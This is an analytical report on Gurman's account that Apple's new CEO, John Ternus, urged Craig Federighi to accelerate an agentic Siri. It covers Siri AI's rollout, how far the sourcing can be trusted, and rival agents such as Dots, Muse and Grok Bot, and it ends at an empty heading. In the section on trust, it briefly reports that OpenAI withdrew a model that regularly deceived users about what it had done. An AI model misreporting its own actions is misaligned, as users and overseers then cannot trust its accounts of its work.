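# John Ternus's reported push for a faster, agentic Siri, November 2026

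## Apple's leadership and Siri before the report

Siri is Apple's voice assistant, built into the iPhone, the Mac and most of its other products. On 8 November 2026 Mark Gurman, who covers Apple for Bloomberg, reported that the company's new chief executive, John Ternus, had pressed its software chief, Craig Federighi, to move faster on artificial intelligence and to turn Siri into an agent that pursues tasks on its own. Apple has not confirmed the account. When the report appeared, Ternus had been in office for just under ten weeks. Apple had released a rebuilt Siri to customers' phones just under eight weeks earlier, more than two years after first promising it.

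### Assistants and agents

An assistant answers one request and then waits for the next, while an AI agent takes a goal, works out the steps and carries them out with little or no further prompting. If an airline cancels a flight and owes the passenger a refund, an assistant can find the booking number in an old email and draft a claim, but the passenger has to send it and remember to check for a reply. An agent told to get the money back would send the claim itself, check for a reply over the following days, supply a receipt if the airline asked for one, and stop once the refund arrived.

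An agent differs from an assistant in that it retains its goal after the conversation ends, so the software rather than the user decides when to act next. An assistant can also complete several steps in answer to one request, and AppleInsider's *Siri AI expands to five more languages* (2026) describes the current Siri as capable of multi-step tasks. Gurman's report is about a Siri that would work as an agent. Schwarzenbach (2026) summarized the report in *iOS 28* for the German site Apfelpage, describing a proactive agent that Apple could introduce in 2027, probably with iOS 28, the next major version of the iPhone's operating system.

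### Ternus, Federighi and Giannandrea

Apple announced on 20 April 2026 that Ternus would succeed Tim Cook as chief executive on 1 September. Cook, who had held the job since 2011, would become executive chairman and keep helping with certain matters, including dealings with policymakers. The board approved the change unanimously, and Ternus joined it the day he became chief executive. He took over a company worth about $4 trillion, with yearly revenue above $416 billion and more than 2.5 billion devices in use.

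Ternus is a mechanical engineer. Smith (2026), in *Meet John Ternus, the 51-year-old former swimming champ*, traced the career for Fortune: a degree from the University of Pennsylvania in 1997, four years at Virtual Research Systems, an early maker of virtual reality headsets, and then Apple's product design team in 2001, where Ternus began with external monitors for the Mac. He became a vice president of hardware engineering in 2013, took charge of iPhone hardware in 2020 and joined the executive team as head of all hardware engineering in 2021. (His age at the appointment is a small point of disagreement. Fortune gave it as 51, and Bloomberg's *Apple’s CEO to Hand Reins to Deputy After Record-Setting Run* (2026) as 50.)

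Apple's April summary of Ternus's record covered the iPad, AirPods, several generations of iPhone and Mac, recycled aluminium and repairability. It did not credit him with running software or AI. On the public evidence, the closest he had come to either was overseeing design. Siegler, in *Apple's Twin Suns*, a commentary written before the succession became official, discussed Gurman's report that Cook had quietly put Ternus in charge of the design teams at the end of 2025. Those teams shape how Apple's software looks, including the much-criticised translucent style called Liquid Glass, but they do not build Siri. Gurman had also described Ternus as a key decision-maker on product plans and features beyond hardware, so he may have had a say in software without holding a software post.

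Federighi has spent most of his working life on operating systems. He worked at NeXT, the computer company Steve Jobs founded after leaving Apple, and joined Apple when it bought NeXT in 1996. Siegler dates his departure to 1999. He then spent a decade at Ariba, an internet commerce company, where he became chief technology officer, and returned to Apple in 2009 to lead engineering for the Mac's operating system. Apple promoted him to senior vice president in August 2012 (Apple, 2012), and he took on the iPhone's software as well. An old company biography, preserved in LittleSis' *Craig Federighi*, also lists Siri among his responsibilities. The software versions it mentions suggest that it dates from about 2017.

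AppleInsider counted Federighi among the top candidates to succeed Cook. Siegler noted that Gurman's reporting left Federighi out and named Sabih Khan, the chief operating officer, as the other internal candidate besides Ternus. The accounts therefore differ on whether Ternus now manages a former rival, and no source establishes that Federighi wanted the job.

For some years Apple kept AI apart from the rest of its software. John Giannandrea, who had come from Google, was senior vice president for machine learning and AI strategy and reported directly to Cook. According to Siegler's summary of an article in The Information by Aaron Tilley and Wayne Ma, Apple brought in Giannandrea partly because Federighi was reluctant to lead an AI effort himself. The same article reported that Mike Rockwell, who was then overseeing early work on the Vision Pro headset, pleaded for more AI in the iPhone's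 software, but Federighi turned him down, worried that the technology was too unpredictable. ChatGPT reportedly changed Federighi's mind. Apple has not published its own account of these discussions.

The separate AI post ended on 1 December 2025, when Apple (2025) announced that Giannandrea was stepping down and would serve as an adviser until he retired in the spring of 2026. Amar Subramanya, another Google veteran, joined as vice president of AI. He took over machine learning research, AI safety and evaluation, and the teams that build Apple's own AI models. The rest of Giannandrea's organisation went to Khan and to Eddy Cue, who runs Apple's services.

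Giannandrea had reported to the chief executive, as Fortune (2025) pointed out, whereas Subramanya reports to Federighi. The change made Federighi responsible both for the operating systems and for the models that Siri runs on. From then on, a chief executive who thought Apple's AI work was too slow would take the complaint to him.

### Siri from June 2024 to June 2026

In June 2024, Apple promised a more personal Siri at WWDC, its annual developer conference. The new version would use information on the user's phone, such as messages and emails, and take actions inside apps. It was part of Apple Intelligence, the company's name for its AI features. According to The Keyword, a technology news site, Apple built much of the iPhone 16's launch marketing around this Siri.

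In March 2025 Apple delayed the Siri features, saying the work was taking "longer than we thought". iPhone 16 buyers filed a class action over the missing features, and Apple settled the case for $250 million. The Keyword dates the settlement to December 2025, while techyes' *Apple ios 27 wwdc 2026* (2026) calls it recent.

Siri changed hands during the delay. Rockwell took over the work, reporting to Federighi, and The Keyword describes his team rebuilding the assistant on a single system based on a large language model, the kind of AI that underlies ChatGPT. No announcement by Apple fixes the date of his appointment. (Later press reports that Rockwell might leave belong to the question of whether Apple can deliver the next Siri on time.)

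The other large decision was to rely on another company's models. According to Siegler, Federighi made that choice, and Apple then compared the candidates internally and Google won. Apple announced early in 2026 that it had picked Google's Gemini for the Siri upgrade.

Descriptions of what Google supplies vary. Siegler wrote that Apple was outsourcing much of the hard work. Engadget's *iOS 27 with Siri AI will be available on September 14* (2026) is more specific, reporting that Apple used Gemini models in training the algorithms that power the new Siri. That description is easier to reconcile with Apple's June 2026 presentation, which credited its own Apple Foundation Models and did not mention Google. Both accounts can be true if the models are Apple's and Gemini helped train them.

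At the time of Siegler's commentary, the first part of the new Siri was due within a couple of months, in iOS 26.4. The personal features arrived later, as part of Siri AI. Apple (2026) introduced Siri AI on 8 June 2026, calling it an entirely new version of the assistant. In the announcement, Federighi said it would help people "find information and get things done throughout the day".

The announcement described four main abilities. Siri AI can search a user's messages, emails and photos for personal details such as a hotel confirmation number. It can answer general questions from the web and take account of what is on the screen. It can also act across apps. For example, a user who gets a text about a potluck dinner can discuss with Siri what to bring, then have it add a recipe to the Notes app. In each of Apple's examples, the user starts the exchange and Siri completes it immediately.

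Apple also said that some of the system's models run on the device and others run on servers through Private Cloud Compute, where it says it does not store personal data and cannot see it. It described a component called the system orchestrator, which connects Siri to an index of the user's content and a set of app functions, both of which stay on the device.

### What came with iOS 27 and what with iOS 27.2

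Developers could test Siri AI from the day of the announcement. The public got it with iOS 27 on 14 September 2026, when Apple published a notice headed "Siri AI, a profoundly more capable and personal assistant, is here". Ternus had been chief executive for two weeks. The release came 27 months after the promise at WWDC 2024. The Keyword gives the gap between promise and delivery as 15 months, which fits only if counted from the delay in March 2025 to the announcement in June 2026.

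Accounts differ on which update brought the personalised Siri to the iPhone. Apple's release notes for iOS 27 list personal context, actions in apps, awareness of the screen and general knowledge as features of that first version, along with the Siri app, where users can return to earlier conversations. 9to5Mac's *iOS 27* reprinted the notes unedited in September. Schwarzenbach, however, credited iOS 27.2, the update of 26 October, with finally bringing the personalised Siri to the iPhone.

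The October update extended an existing assistant. ソフトアンテナ's *iOS 27.2配信開始 Siri AIが日本語を含む新言語に対応* (2026), an article on a Japanese software blog, gives the fullest list of changes and reprints Apple's notes.

| | iOS 27 (14 September 2026) | Added by iOS 27.2 (26 October 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Languages | English | French, Japanese, Korean, Portuguese and Spanish |
| Personal material Siri can use | Messages, emails, photos, and apps whose developers connect them to Apple's Spotlight search | Photos attached to messages, calendar invitees, voicemail, Safari browsing history and reading list |
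| Past conversations | The user can reopen them in the Siri app | Siri can recall them when it answers |
| Actions | Actions across apps, a Siri mode in the camera, drafting and editing of text | No new kind of action for Siri; the Messages app gains suggestions for calendar entries and reminders |
| Privacy settings | Personal data protected through on-device processing and Private Cloud Compute | Detailed control over which apps' information Siri can reach |

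Schwarzenbach's version has some possible explanations. Apple wrote in September that Siri AI "is rolling out to users", so some owners may have received it weeks after they installed iOS 27. The October update also gave Siri a memory of past conversations and more personal material to draw on, so a user could reasonably have felt that Siri became personal only then. Language does not explain the difference, since German was not among the five additions.

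iOS 27.2 mostly expanded what Siri can see and remember, with little change to what it can do. The feature in iOS 27 closest to a persistent agent was Notify Me in Safari, which can periodically check a webpage for a price change or a restocked item. It alerts the user but does not make the purchase.

The timing also affects how much of this autumn's Siri can be credited to the new chief executive. Miller (2026) reports in *iOS 27.2 now available* that Apple released the first test version of iOS 27.2 on 16 September, two days after iOS 27 and about two weeks into Ternus's tenure. iOS 27.1 ran only on the iPhone Duo, Apple's first folding phone. 9to5Mac reported that Apple had promised five more languages for October at its 9 September product event, and Apple met that date. Work that was so far along by mid-September must have begun under Cook.

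Siri AI is still available to only some of Apple's customers. On iPhone, it requires a 15 Pro, a 15 Pro Max or any model from the 16 onwards, and the more expressive voices require even newer hardware. Apple has not released it in China, where Apple says it is working through regulatory requirements.

In the European Union, people can use Siri AI on the Mac and the Vision Pro but not on an iPhone or iPad. Apple's *Due to DMA, Siri AI delayed in EU for iOS 27* (2026) blames the Digital Markets Act, the EU's competition law for large technology platforms, and says regulators accepted none of the company's proposals for launching Siri AI while safely supporting rival assistants. This is only Apple's account of the negotiations. The restriction was still in force after iOS 27.2.

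Apple was meanwhile testing another update, iOS 27.3. According to MacRumors' *Apple Announces When iOS 27 and Revamped 'Siri AI' Will Be Released* (2026), a second test version came out on 16 November, eight days after Gurman's newsletter.

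## What the report of 8 November 2026 says and how well it is supported

Gurman reported the story in Power On, his weekly Bloomberg newsletter about Apple. The newsletter is paywalled, so many readers learned of the story through other sites, chiefly MacRumors and 9to5Mac, which repeated parts of it the same day. The story combines two items from the newsletter, one about a private meeting between Ternus and Federighi and the other about a plan to make Siri work more like an agent. Other items covered the iOS 28 development schedule and Rockwell's possible departure.

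The two items contain claims of quite different kinds.

| Claim | Kind of claim | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Ternus and Federighi met privately in recent weeks | Reported event | Unnamed sources |
| Ternus told Federighi to "accelerate" the software roadmap and go beyond the necessary Siri improvements | Reported speech | Unnamed sources, with one word quoted |
| Ternus is frustrated that Apple lacks its rivals' urgency about AI | Description of a state of mind | Unnamed sources |
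| Apple ultimately wants Siri to pursue goals as rival agents do | Reported intention | Something Gurman heard from an unnamed source |
| Siri could become more like an agent as early as 2027 | Forecast | Gurman's own belief |

### The meeting

*Ternus chce szybszych aktualizacji oprogramowania* (Kolacz, 2026), a Polish account based on 9to5Mac and MacRumors, reports that Ternus and Federighi met privately in recent weeks. The retellings do not include the exact date, the names of anyone else present or Federighi's response.

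"Accelerate" is the only word that can be attributed to Ternus with reasonable confidence. Six retellings in five languages put it in quotation marks, which suggests that Gurman presented it as Ternus's own. The rest of the instruction is less certain. 凤凰网's *苹果AI计划曝光* (2026), a Chinese article based on MacRumors, also puts quotation marks around the phrase about moving quickly beyond merely necessary improvements to Siri, but Rechsteiner's *Bericht* (2026), an article for the Swiss site Macprime, paraphrases the same content. The Chinese article may therefore be quoting Gurman's summary rather than Ternus. Even "accelerate" came to Gurman from someone's memory of a conversation, unless there is a recording or memo that the retellings do not mention.

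Ternus's frustration is harder to establish than the instruction. Someone who attended could report his words, but his mood is an inference unless he described it himself. The retellings also disagree about what frustrated him. Rechsteiner writes that it was Apple's failure to approach AI with the same urgency as its competitors, and Kolacz describes much the same impatience. TecStudio's *Ternus cobra de Federighi aceleração no software após reunião a portas fechadas* (2026), a Brazilian article based on 9to5Mac, instead attributes the frustration to Federighi's own reluctance to embrace AI.

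The difference matters because a chief executive can find the whole company slow without blaming one subordinate. TecStudio's account is the less reliable one, as it says Ternus had barely completed a year in the job, but he had been there for only ten weeks. The company-wide complaint is the safer reading, though the personal one may reflect something in Gurman's text.

### The plan for Siri

*애플 시리, 이르면 내년 스스로 목표 쫓는 AI 에이전트로 변신…CEO가 ‘가속’ 압박* (송, 2026), an article on the Korean site Wikitree, gives the most careful account of Gurman's reasoning. Gurman first mentioned three rival agents, OpenAI's Dots, Meta's Muse and Grok. He had heard that Apple ultimately wanted to move in the same direction, and he believed it could make Siri more like an agent as early as the following year.

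The direction for Siri came from a source, but the possible 2027 date came from Gurman himself. Several outlets missed this distinction. Gizchina's *Apple Plans Agent Siri for 2027, China Waits* (2026) attributes the 2027 possibility to Gurman's sources, and Schock (2026), in *Gerücht*, writing for a German smart-home site, does nearly the same. 凤凰网 gives both versions, presenting the date in its introduction as something Gurman had learned but quoting a passage in which he says he believes it.

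Apple is also less committed to an agentic Siri than some headlines suggest. MacDailyNews' *Apple explores agentic AI for Siri so it can finish tasks* (2026) calls the plans exploratory, and the newsletter's web address contains the words "apple explores". 송 adds that Gurman identified iOS 28 as Apple's next major software milestone, but that nobody has confirmed an agentic Siri for that release. MacDailyNews' full headline nevertheless places the feature in iOS 28.

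The source of two other phrases is unclear. The coming capabilities were called "promising", but none of the retellings attributes the word to Ternus or Gurman. Nor do any of them quote Ternus as saying "as fast as possible". The nearest wording is in two headlines, MobileSyrup's *Apple pushing to get more agentic Siri ASAP* (2026) and Chawake's *Apple CEO reportedly wants an agentic Siri, and he wants it fast* (2026). Both read as paraphrases of the instruction to accelerate, but they are stronger than it. Taken literally, "as fast as possible" leaves very little room for the testing and privacy work that a request to speed up a roadmap still allows.

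### One source, many retellings

The wording grew stronger as the story spread. *Ternus Reportedly Urges Federighi to Accelerate Apple's AI Plans* (Levytam, 2026) uses the verb "urges", and Kolacz has Ternus encouraging his software chief. TecStudio describes a clear order. In *El CEO de Apple exigiría al jefe de software una estrategia*, an article for the Argentine outlet Infobae, Montoro (2026) writes that Ternus "demands" a more ambitious strategy.

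Some outlets also added material. Montoro lists Google and Anthropic among the rivals with autonomous agents, although Gurman's comparison, as MacRumors relayed it, named only Dots, Muse and Grok. Montoro also says that Apple fired its previous AI chief, which is not how Apple described Giannandrea's exit. Like other retellings, TecStudio reports that Federighi plans 12 to 18 months ahead while the hardware teams plan for several years, but it adds that Ternus wants to end the mismatch. Kolacz and Rechsteiner report the difference without attributing that wish to him. MacDailyNews writes that Ternus "has been pressing" the software leadership, which suggests repeated pressure, although only one meeting was reported.

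The more than a dozen articles that appeared between 8 and 10 November, in at least seven languages, should not be counted as separate confirmations. 凤凰网 relied on MacRumors and TecStudio on 9to5Mac, while Rechsteiner, Gizchina and MacDailyNews cite the newsletter directly. In *Apple*, a second article for the same German site, Schock (2026) acknowledges relying on 9to5Mac because of Bloomberg's paywall. Schock, TecStudio, Levytam and 송 published five articles between them in little more than two hours, which is hardly enough time to find another source with knowledge of a private meeting.

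송 reports that the site iPhone in Canada cited people familiar with the matter on Ternus's dissatisfaction with Apple's cautious approach to AI. These people are most probably Gurman's sources, because the other details 송 takes from the site, including Rockwell's possible departure and employees' complaints about Federighi, match Gurman's newsletter. Gizchina draws on a separate source, a post on the Chinese network Weibo, but only for the claim that the Chinese version of Siri must finish its basic functions first.

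No other newsroom appears to have independently confirmed the meeting. Gizchina warns that the report rests on unnamed sources and a single newsletter. Apple had not commented when Schock wrote on 8 November, and Rechsteiner's account two days later includes no comment from the company. Apple's silence is weak evidence either way, because companies often don't respond to accounts of internal meetings, whether true or false.

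Some public evidence supports the direction of the plan, but not the account of the meeting. According to 송, who cites the site iThinkDifferent, Ternus said on his first earnings call as chief executive, days before the newsletter, that Siri AI's architecture left room to add agent functions over time. That makes it quite believable that Apple is exploring an agentic Siri, but it doesn't indicate that Ternus was dissatisfied with Federighi.

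Anonymous sourcing has a similar limit, because readers cannot judge, as Gurman can, whether his sources were in a position to know. The retellings leave out how many people described the meeting to him and whether any of them attended it. If only two people were in the room, every account starts with one of them, and a routine request could have become a rebuke after being passed on to a colleague just once.

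The sources' motives are also unknown. Kolacz reports that some employees in software engineering and design feel they have limited influence over products because Federighi defends his own view so thoroughly. Nothing establishes that these employees described the meeting, but if they did, they had a reason to stress the parts that reflected badly on him. This possible bias casts more doubt on the tone of the account than on whether the two men met.

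### Gurman's record on Siri

Gurman's earlier reporting on Siri has been more accurate about what Apple was building than about when it would arrive. In January 2026 he reported that Apple planned to turn Siri into a chatbot with iOS 27. Almost five months later, on 8 June, Apple announced a Siri with a chat interface and its own app at its developer conference (Kahney, 2026, *Siri gets major redesign with chat interface and dedicated app*). His report was correct about both the product and the iOS release.

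His dates have held up less well. In June 2025 he reported that Apple was aiming to release the delayed Siri features in spring 2026. In February 2026 he reported that problems in testing could push some of them into later updates, and customers finally received them in September, with iOS 27. The first report may have described Apple's target correctly, in which case the mistake was Apple's. For anyone who planned around the date, the result was the same. Schock reaches a similar verdict, calling Gurman mostly reliable on Apple's internal affairs but not always right on details and schedules. (Schock's site discloses that it uses AI tools for research and writing, so this is hardly an expert assessment.)

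The 2027 forecast is weaker than the June 2025 forecast that slipped, because Gurman was giving his own estimate in November 2026 rather than reporting an internal Apple target, as he had been in 2025.

Reports of private meetings are a separate test of Gurman's reliability, and he has described at least one other such meeting in detail. 9to5Mac's *Here’s how Apple’s internal AI pivot happened, per Bloomberg* relays his June 2026 account of Apple executives meeting without Cook around early 2025, in a conference room near Federighi's software department. AppleInsider's *One fateful meeting in 2025 put Apple Intelligence and Siri on the* adds that the executives recognised how badly the AI work was going and began preparing a recommendation for Cook, who by then had little confidence in Giannandrea. Federighi led most of the discussion, with Giannandrea present, and Rockwell volunteered to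 fix Siri.

Later events fit that account, since Rockwell took over Siri and Giannandrea left. Fortune had also published an article, while Giannandrea was still in his post, saying that Cook had lost faith in his ability to execute on new products. But Gurman published the scene itself more than a year after it happened, when the outcome was already public, and an account written after the outcome is known will tend to fit it. The November 2026 report appeared within weeks of the meeting it describes, so it is too early for events to have confirmed or contradicted it.

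Bloomberg has also reported what Apple executives said at a company-wide meeting. 9to5Mac's *Apple exec says Siri will get ‘much bigger upgrade than we envisioned’* relays Bloomberg's account that Federighi told staff the new Siri would go further than Apple had first planned. The Siri that Apple announced in June 2026 was indeed a larger change than the one it had promised in 2024. However, hundreds or thousands of employees can hear a speech at such a meeting, and any of them could easily correct an error in the report, a check that is missing for a conversation between two executives.

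### AppleInsider's objection

On the day the newsletter appeared, AppleInsider's *Apple leadership allegedly has differing views on AI strategy* (2026) objected to the idea of a rift at the top of Apple. It pointed out that the report suggests continuing internal battles even though Apple has seemingly kept to the strategy Giannandrea set nearly a decade ago. Giannandrea had led the AI team since 2018, according to The Information's *Apple Discusses Google Hosting New Siri as Need for Cloud Help Grows*. On this view, if Apple's leaders were really fighting over strategy, the strategy should have changed more in eight years.

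Whether Apple changed its strategy depends on how the term is defined. The on-device models and privacy protections in the June 2026 announcement support AppleInsider's view that it did not. But 9to5Mac's summary of Gurman's June report describes a full overhaul of strategy and treats the partnership with Google as a major shift. Apple kept its approach to the product but changed who supplied the technology and who ran the work.

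The objection weakens the claim that Ternus and Federighi disagree about Apple's direction, because Ternus reportedly asked for more speed and ambition without asking Federighi to abandon the existing approach. It does not cast doubt on the meeting itself, since a new chief executive could well complain about a strategy that has barely moved.

Apple's leaders disagreed over the pace of AI work before Ternus's promotion, and then too a hardware chief wanted more than the rest of the leadership did. In AppleInsider's retelling of the 2025 meeting, Dan Riccio, a former head of hardware, had raised the need for an AI leader on the executive team about a decade earlier and asked Rockwell for a five-year plan to rework Siri, but the top executives showed little interest.

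Federighi's role also doesn't fit a simple rift. The newsletter describes him as sceptical of AI, but he led most of the 2025 discussion about rescuing it, and the rebuilt Siri reached customers while he was in charge. Kolacz and Schock both report no sign that he is leaving. Nobody has reported his reply to Ternus, which would be better evidence about any rift than the instruction is.

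## The case for speed: Ternus's reported view

The only parts of the case for speed that Gurman attributes to Ternus are the instruction to accelerate and frustration that Apple lacks its competitors' urgency. The retellings of the newsletter do not include Ternus's reasons, so the argument for speed has to come from other people.

Gurman thinks consumer and market demand leaves Apple little choice but to build an agent, according to すまほん!!'s *ターナスCEO、Appleの遅れたAI開発の「加速」を要求。SiriがAIエージェントに進化へ！* (2026), a Japanese account of the newsletter. Herrera (2026), in *Can Apple’s incoming CEO bring back the product design mojo*, quotes a broader warning from Gene Munster, a veteran Apple analyst turned investor. Munster said that AI is changing how people use devices, and that if Apple fails to reinvent itself, somebody will come out with "something 10 times better". That is a good reason for Apple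 to act, but a weaker reason to rush, because Munster expected this to happen slowly and was speaking in July, before any of the agents Gurman named had launched.

### The agents Gurman named

Gurman listed Grok alongside Dots and Muse. MacDailyNews identifies this Grok as Grok Bot, the agent from Elon Musk's SpaceXAI. All three agents appeared in the three months before the newsletter, two of them after Ternus took office.

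OpenAI launched Dots on 29 September 2026, two weeks after iOS 27. A Dot is a personal agent inside ChatGPT that keeps working between conversations. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* gives examples of unprompted help, such as noticing an unexpected rise in an internet bill and looking for a better deal. A Dot can also find that a recently bought television has dropped in price, check the shop's price-match policy and, once the user approves, start a refund request. Keverenge (2026), in *OpenAI's answer to Meta Muse is a cute AI agent*, reports that a Dot's unprompted background research uses read-only tools and sensitive jobs such as changing a password are left to the user.

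Meta launched Muse on 8 September, according to its *Introducing Muse* (2026), though a later Associated Press story puts the launch in August. The user gives Muse a goal, such as setting up a business, and it draws up a plan and moves the work forward on its own. Ortutay (2026), in *Meta launches personal AI agent, Muse, emphasizes safety and privacy*, quotes Meta as saying Muse can fill out forms and negotiate for the user. It keeps working after the user closes the app and sends a notification when it needs approval.

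Grok Bot is aimed more at offices. SpaceXAI's *Introducing Grok Bot* (2026), which announced the test version on 11 August, says it began as an internal prototype that staff used for sales, marketing and bug fixes. At that stage, the user handed over a job and the bot came back when it needed approval. By early September, SpaceXAI's *Designing Grok Bot for a world of persistent agents* (2026) was describing work that starts without a prompt. Version 1.0 followed on 2 November, six days before Gurman's newsletter. SpaceXSI's *Introducing Grok Bot 1.0* (2026), which uses a new form of the company's name, says bots can now recognise work that needs doing and offer to do it.

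| | ChatGPT Dots | Muse | Grok Bot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest price, early December 2026 | $20 a month, as part of ChatGPT Plus | Free | Included in paid SuperGrok and Cursor plans |
| How an iPhone owner uses it | ChatGPT app | Muse app or WhatsApp | Grok Bot app |
| What it can reach | More than 4,000 apps through plug-ins, plus websites | Everyday apps and websites, through its own browser | Apps, inboxes and websites that it signs into |
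| Published user numbers | No figure available | More than 10 million accounts in the US and Canada by 21 October | No figure available |

The price of Dots has fallen quickly. At launch, a personal account needed ChatGPT Pro, which starts at $100 a month. Keverenge (2026) reports in *OpenAI brings its always-on Dots AI agents to ChatGPT Plus users worldwide* that OpenAI extended Dots to the $20 plan on 2 December, after a trial with some subscribers in November. That change came after Gurman's newsletter, so it cannot have influenced what Ternus reportedly told Federighi.

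*Grok Bot is an all-new iPhone and Mac app* (Hall, 2026) reported on launch day that only the most expensive tiers included Grok Bot. But SpaceXAI's announcement also lists cheaper plans, perhaps because the company widened access and updated the page.

All three agents run in the cloud, so they mainly reach the user's accounts rather than the phone itself. The difference can be hard to notice. ChatGPT can connect to Apple's iCloud, according to a news item on the page of MacRumors' *OpenAI Debuts ChatGPT Work Agent and New GPT-5.6 Models* (2026). It can then change events that show up in the iPhone's Calendar app, read and send iCloud mail, and look up contacts. But iOS isolates apps from one another, so the ChatGPT app cannot open a banking app on the same phone and tap through it as the owner would. Apple controls that kind of access and can give it to Siri.

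### From convenience to dependence

The case for speed is that once people give an agent access to their accounts and let it learn their habits, they would find it hard to leave. The agent, rather than the phone, would then determine which apps and services they use, and Apple would lose its position as the way into them.

Muse is the best evidence that people will hand over access. On Meta's 21 October earnings call, Mark Zuckerberg said that more than 10 million people in the US and Canada had set up accounts (Veiga, 2026, *Meta Q3 revenue tops estimates*). That is a fast start for a product that was six weeks old and open only to adults. But the figure doesn't show how many people connected an inbox or were still using Muse a month later. Ortutay ended the launch story by asking whether people would actually use Muse. Sign-ups don't settle that, because Meta, whose other apps average 3.64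 billion daily users, can easily get a lot of people to try something once.

Dots have a narrower potential audience because ChatGPT's Free and Go plans do not include them (Thesis9, *Does ChatGPT Plus Have a Dot Now?*, 2026).

An agent also needs a lot of access to be useful. Casey Newton, who writes the technology newsletter Platformer, tried a Dot with his own work. According to *OpenAI Unveils Dots, a Paid Work-Focused AI Agent, at Dev Day* (2026), which summarizes his account, the Dot declined a radio request that clashed with his schedule and drafted an email to a lawyer. When an insurance broker sent a form, the Dot found the lease and took other answers from city websites and the company's budget. Newton was impressed, but someone who had connected only a calendar would have got little of this help.

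The same summary says that using an agent takes a massive amount of trust. The day before OpenAI launched Dots, it announced that it had scrapped a newer model, partly because the model regularly deceived users about what it had done. Dots run on an earlier model that OpenAI says is much better behaved, but some people will presumably still wait before trusting an agent, which gives Apple time.

The claim about switching costs has a plausible mechanism but very little data behind it. Keverenge recommends ChatGPT Plus over the free Muse mainly to people who already do much of their work in ChatGPT, because a Dot can use what ChatGPT remembers, which saves them from briefing a separate app. The same reasoning would apply to someone who had used a Dot for a year and was considering Siri.

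A user who switched to another agent could easily replace some of what they left behind. Mail and calendars stay with the companies that provide them, and a Dot can use logins saved in 1Password, an independent password manager. The ChatGPT app lists everything a Dot is working on or monitoring, so its owner could type the same standing tasks into another agent in a few minutes. The Dot's knowledge of the user's preferences is harder to move, since much of it may never have been written down as instructions.

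OpenAI is also adding features that would make leaving harder. ChatGPT has a password manager and, in the US, a wallet that lets a Dot pay for purchases the user approves. Dots will soon have email addresses. Once colleagues and clients are used to copying a Dot into scheduling threads, replacing it would be a bit like changing one's own email address. Grok Bot's shared bots could have a similar effect in an office, because one employee cannot move the whole team's bot to another service.

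For now this is mostly a prediction. Nobody outside the companies and their early testers has used any of the three for even four months, and there appear to be no published retention figures. The price cut is ambiguous evidence. OpenAI may have made it because it expects to keep the customers it wins, or because it had to respond to a free rival that customers could easily choose instead. People can also use more than one agent, such as Muse for shopping and a Dot for work, and could add Siri without giving up either.

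### Apple's place between users and apps

One of OpenAI's launch demonstrations shows how a phone maker could lose its position. A Dot detects that its user is working through dinner, checks the calendar and suggests two delivery options with prices. The user picks one and approves the order without looking through the apps on the home screen, so whoever runs the agent has more influence over which restaurants and delivery services get considered.

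Apple would lose influence over the choice of that meal, but not a commission, because its App Store commissions apply to digital goods rather than takeaway food. Meta clearly hopes to make money from such influence, since Zuckerberg has said the company plans to fund Muse by taking a cut of transactions. *Mark Zuckerberg says Meta is 'entering a new phase' with Muse* (Bell, 2026) reports that Zuckerberg expects the agent to bring in more revenue per user than Meta's apps do, though he is also selling the product.

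Apple's own figures show no sign of displacement so far. About 2.5 billion of its devices are in use, and Herrera reports that it has earned close to $1 billion in App Store fees from AI companies. Carolina Milanesi, a longtime Apple analyst, told Herrera that Apple still has the broadest reach of any consumer hardware brand. Agents threaten Apple's business but have also added to it. Grok Bot, for example, arrived on the iPhone while its Android version was still "coming soon".

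These numbers are reassuring about the iPhone as a product, but they are a poor test of the argument. An iPhone owner who delegates all their shopping to Muse still counts towards the 2.5 billion. Displacement would show up first as people opening fewer apps or making fewer purchases through them, and the reporting on the three agents gives no figures for either.

A more distant threat is that an AI company sells people the device as well. iClarified's *OpenAI Brings Dots to Its $20 ChatGPT Plus Plan* reports that Meta's $299 Muse Charm, an AI device, is on sale in the US. OpenAI bought io Products, the hardware start-up of Apple's former design chief Jony Ive, in 2025. Apple gets 51% of its revenue from the iPhone, so a device that replaced the phone would hurt it far more than an agent that runs on one. There is no evidence yet that people are replacing their phones with either company's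 hardware.

### Apple's record as a late entrant

The main objection to haste is that Apple has often entered markets late and done well. The iPod followed other digital music players, the iPhone followed the BlackBerry, and the Apple Watch followed Pebble's smartwatch. In each case Apple could learn from products that people had already tried. Siri's history also suggests that being early is not enough. Apple put it on the iPhone in 2011, three years before Amazon introduced Alexa, and still had to rebuild it.

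But not all of Apple's late entries have gone well. The HomePod speaker came after Amazon's Echo and never matched its reach. Christopher Stringer, a designer who worked on it, left Apple in 2017, frustrated that the company treated it as an accessory. Herrera also counts the Vision Pro headset as a commercial disappointment. The former employees, investors and analysts in Herrera's article say Apple has not created or transformed a product category since the Apple Watch in 2015, and some say since the original iPhone, so the successes behind the objection are rather old.

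Supporters of speed can also reply that users may find agents harder to switch away from than those earlier products. People replaced a music player every few years and could copy their songs to the next one, so a late entrant had regular chances to win them over. An agent does not wear out, and SpaceXAI advertises bots that "get sharper the more you work together". If that is true, a newcomer falls further behind each month people spend with a rival's agent.

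Apple is better placed than most newcomers to overcome this. The iPhone already holds its owner's messages, photos and calendar, and Siri AI can search them, so an agentic Siri could draw on that material from the first day. It would still lack standing tasks and experience of how the user likes things done, but a new rival would lack the personal material as well.

Some of the better evidence for hurrying comes from markets where rivals' agents arrived before Siri AI. Muse reached Japan on 23 October, three days before Siri AI gained Japanese. In the European Economic Area, Dots launched only for business customers, but OpenAI opened it to personal subscribers on 2 December, when iPhone owners in the EU still could not use Siri AI. People in these markets can get used to a rival's agent before they have much chance to try Apple's assistant. Faster engineering would not necessarily help in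 Europe, though, because Apple attributes the delay there to its dispute with regulators.

On balance, the evidence from 2026 favours the objection, provided that Apple is about a year late and not several. People are willing to try agents, but nobody has shown that they keep using the same one, and Apple still seems to be retaining its customers. The case for starting now is stronger than the case for rushing a release, particularly since Apple's yearly release cycle could turn a small delay into a long one.

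A free version of Dots would change that assessment more than any other foreseeable development. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told reporters at the September launch to expect a mass-market product "for billions of people someday". If OpenAI released one before Apple had its own agent, far more iPhone owners could get used to a rival's service than will pay $20 a month for one.

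## The case for caution: Federighi's reported doubts and Apple's public statements

In his newsletter, Gurman also described Federighi, the executive who would have to deliver an agentic Siri. In Rechsteiner's summary, Federighi is an AI sceptic with doubts about privacy, security and the technology's effects on society and jobs. When colleagues disagree with him, he reportedly often keeps arguing until they give up.

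### Federighi's reported and public views

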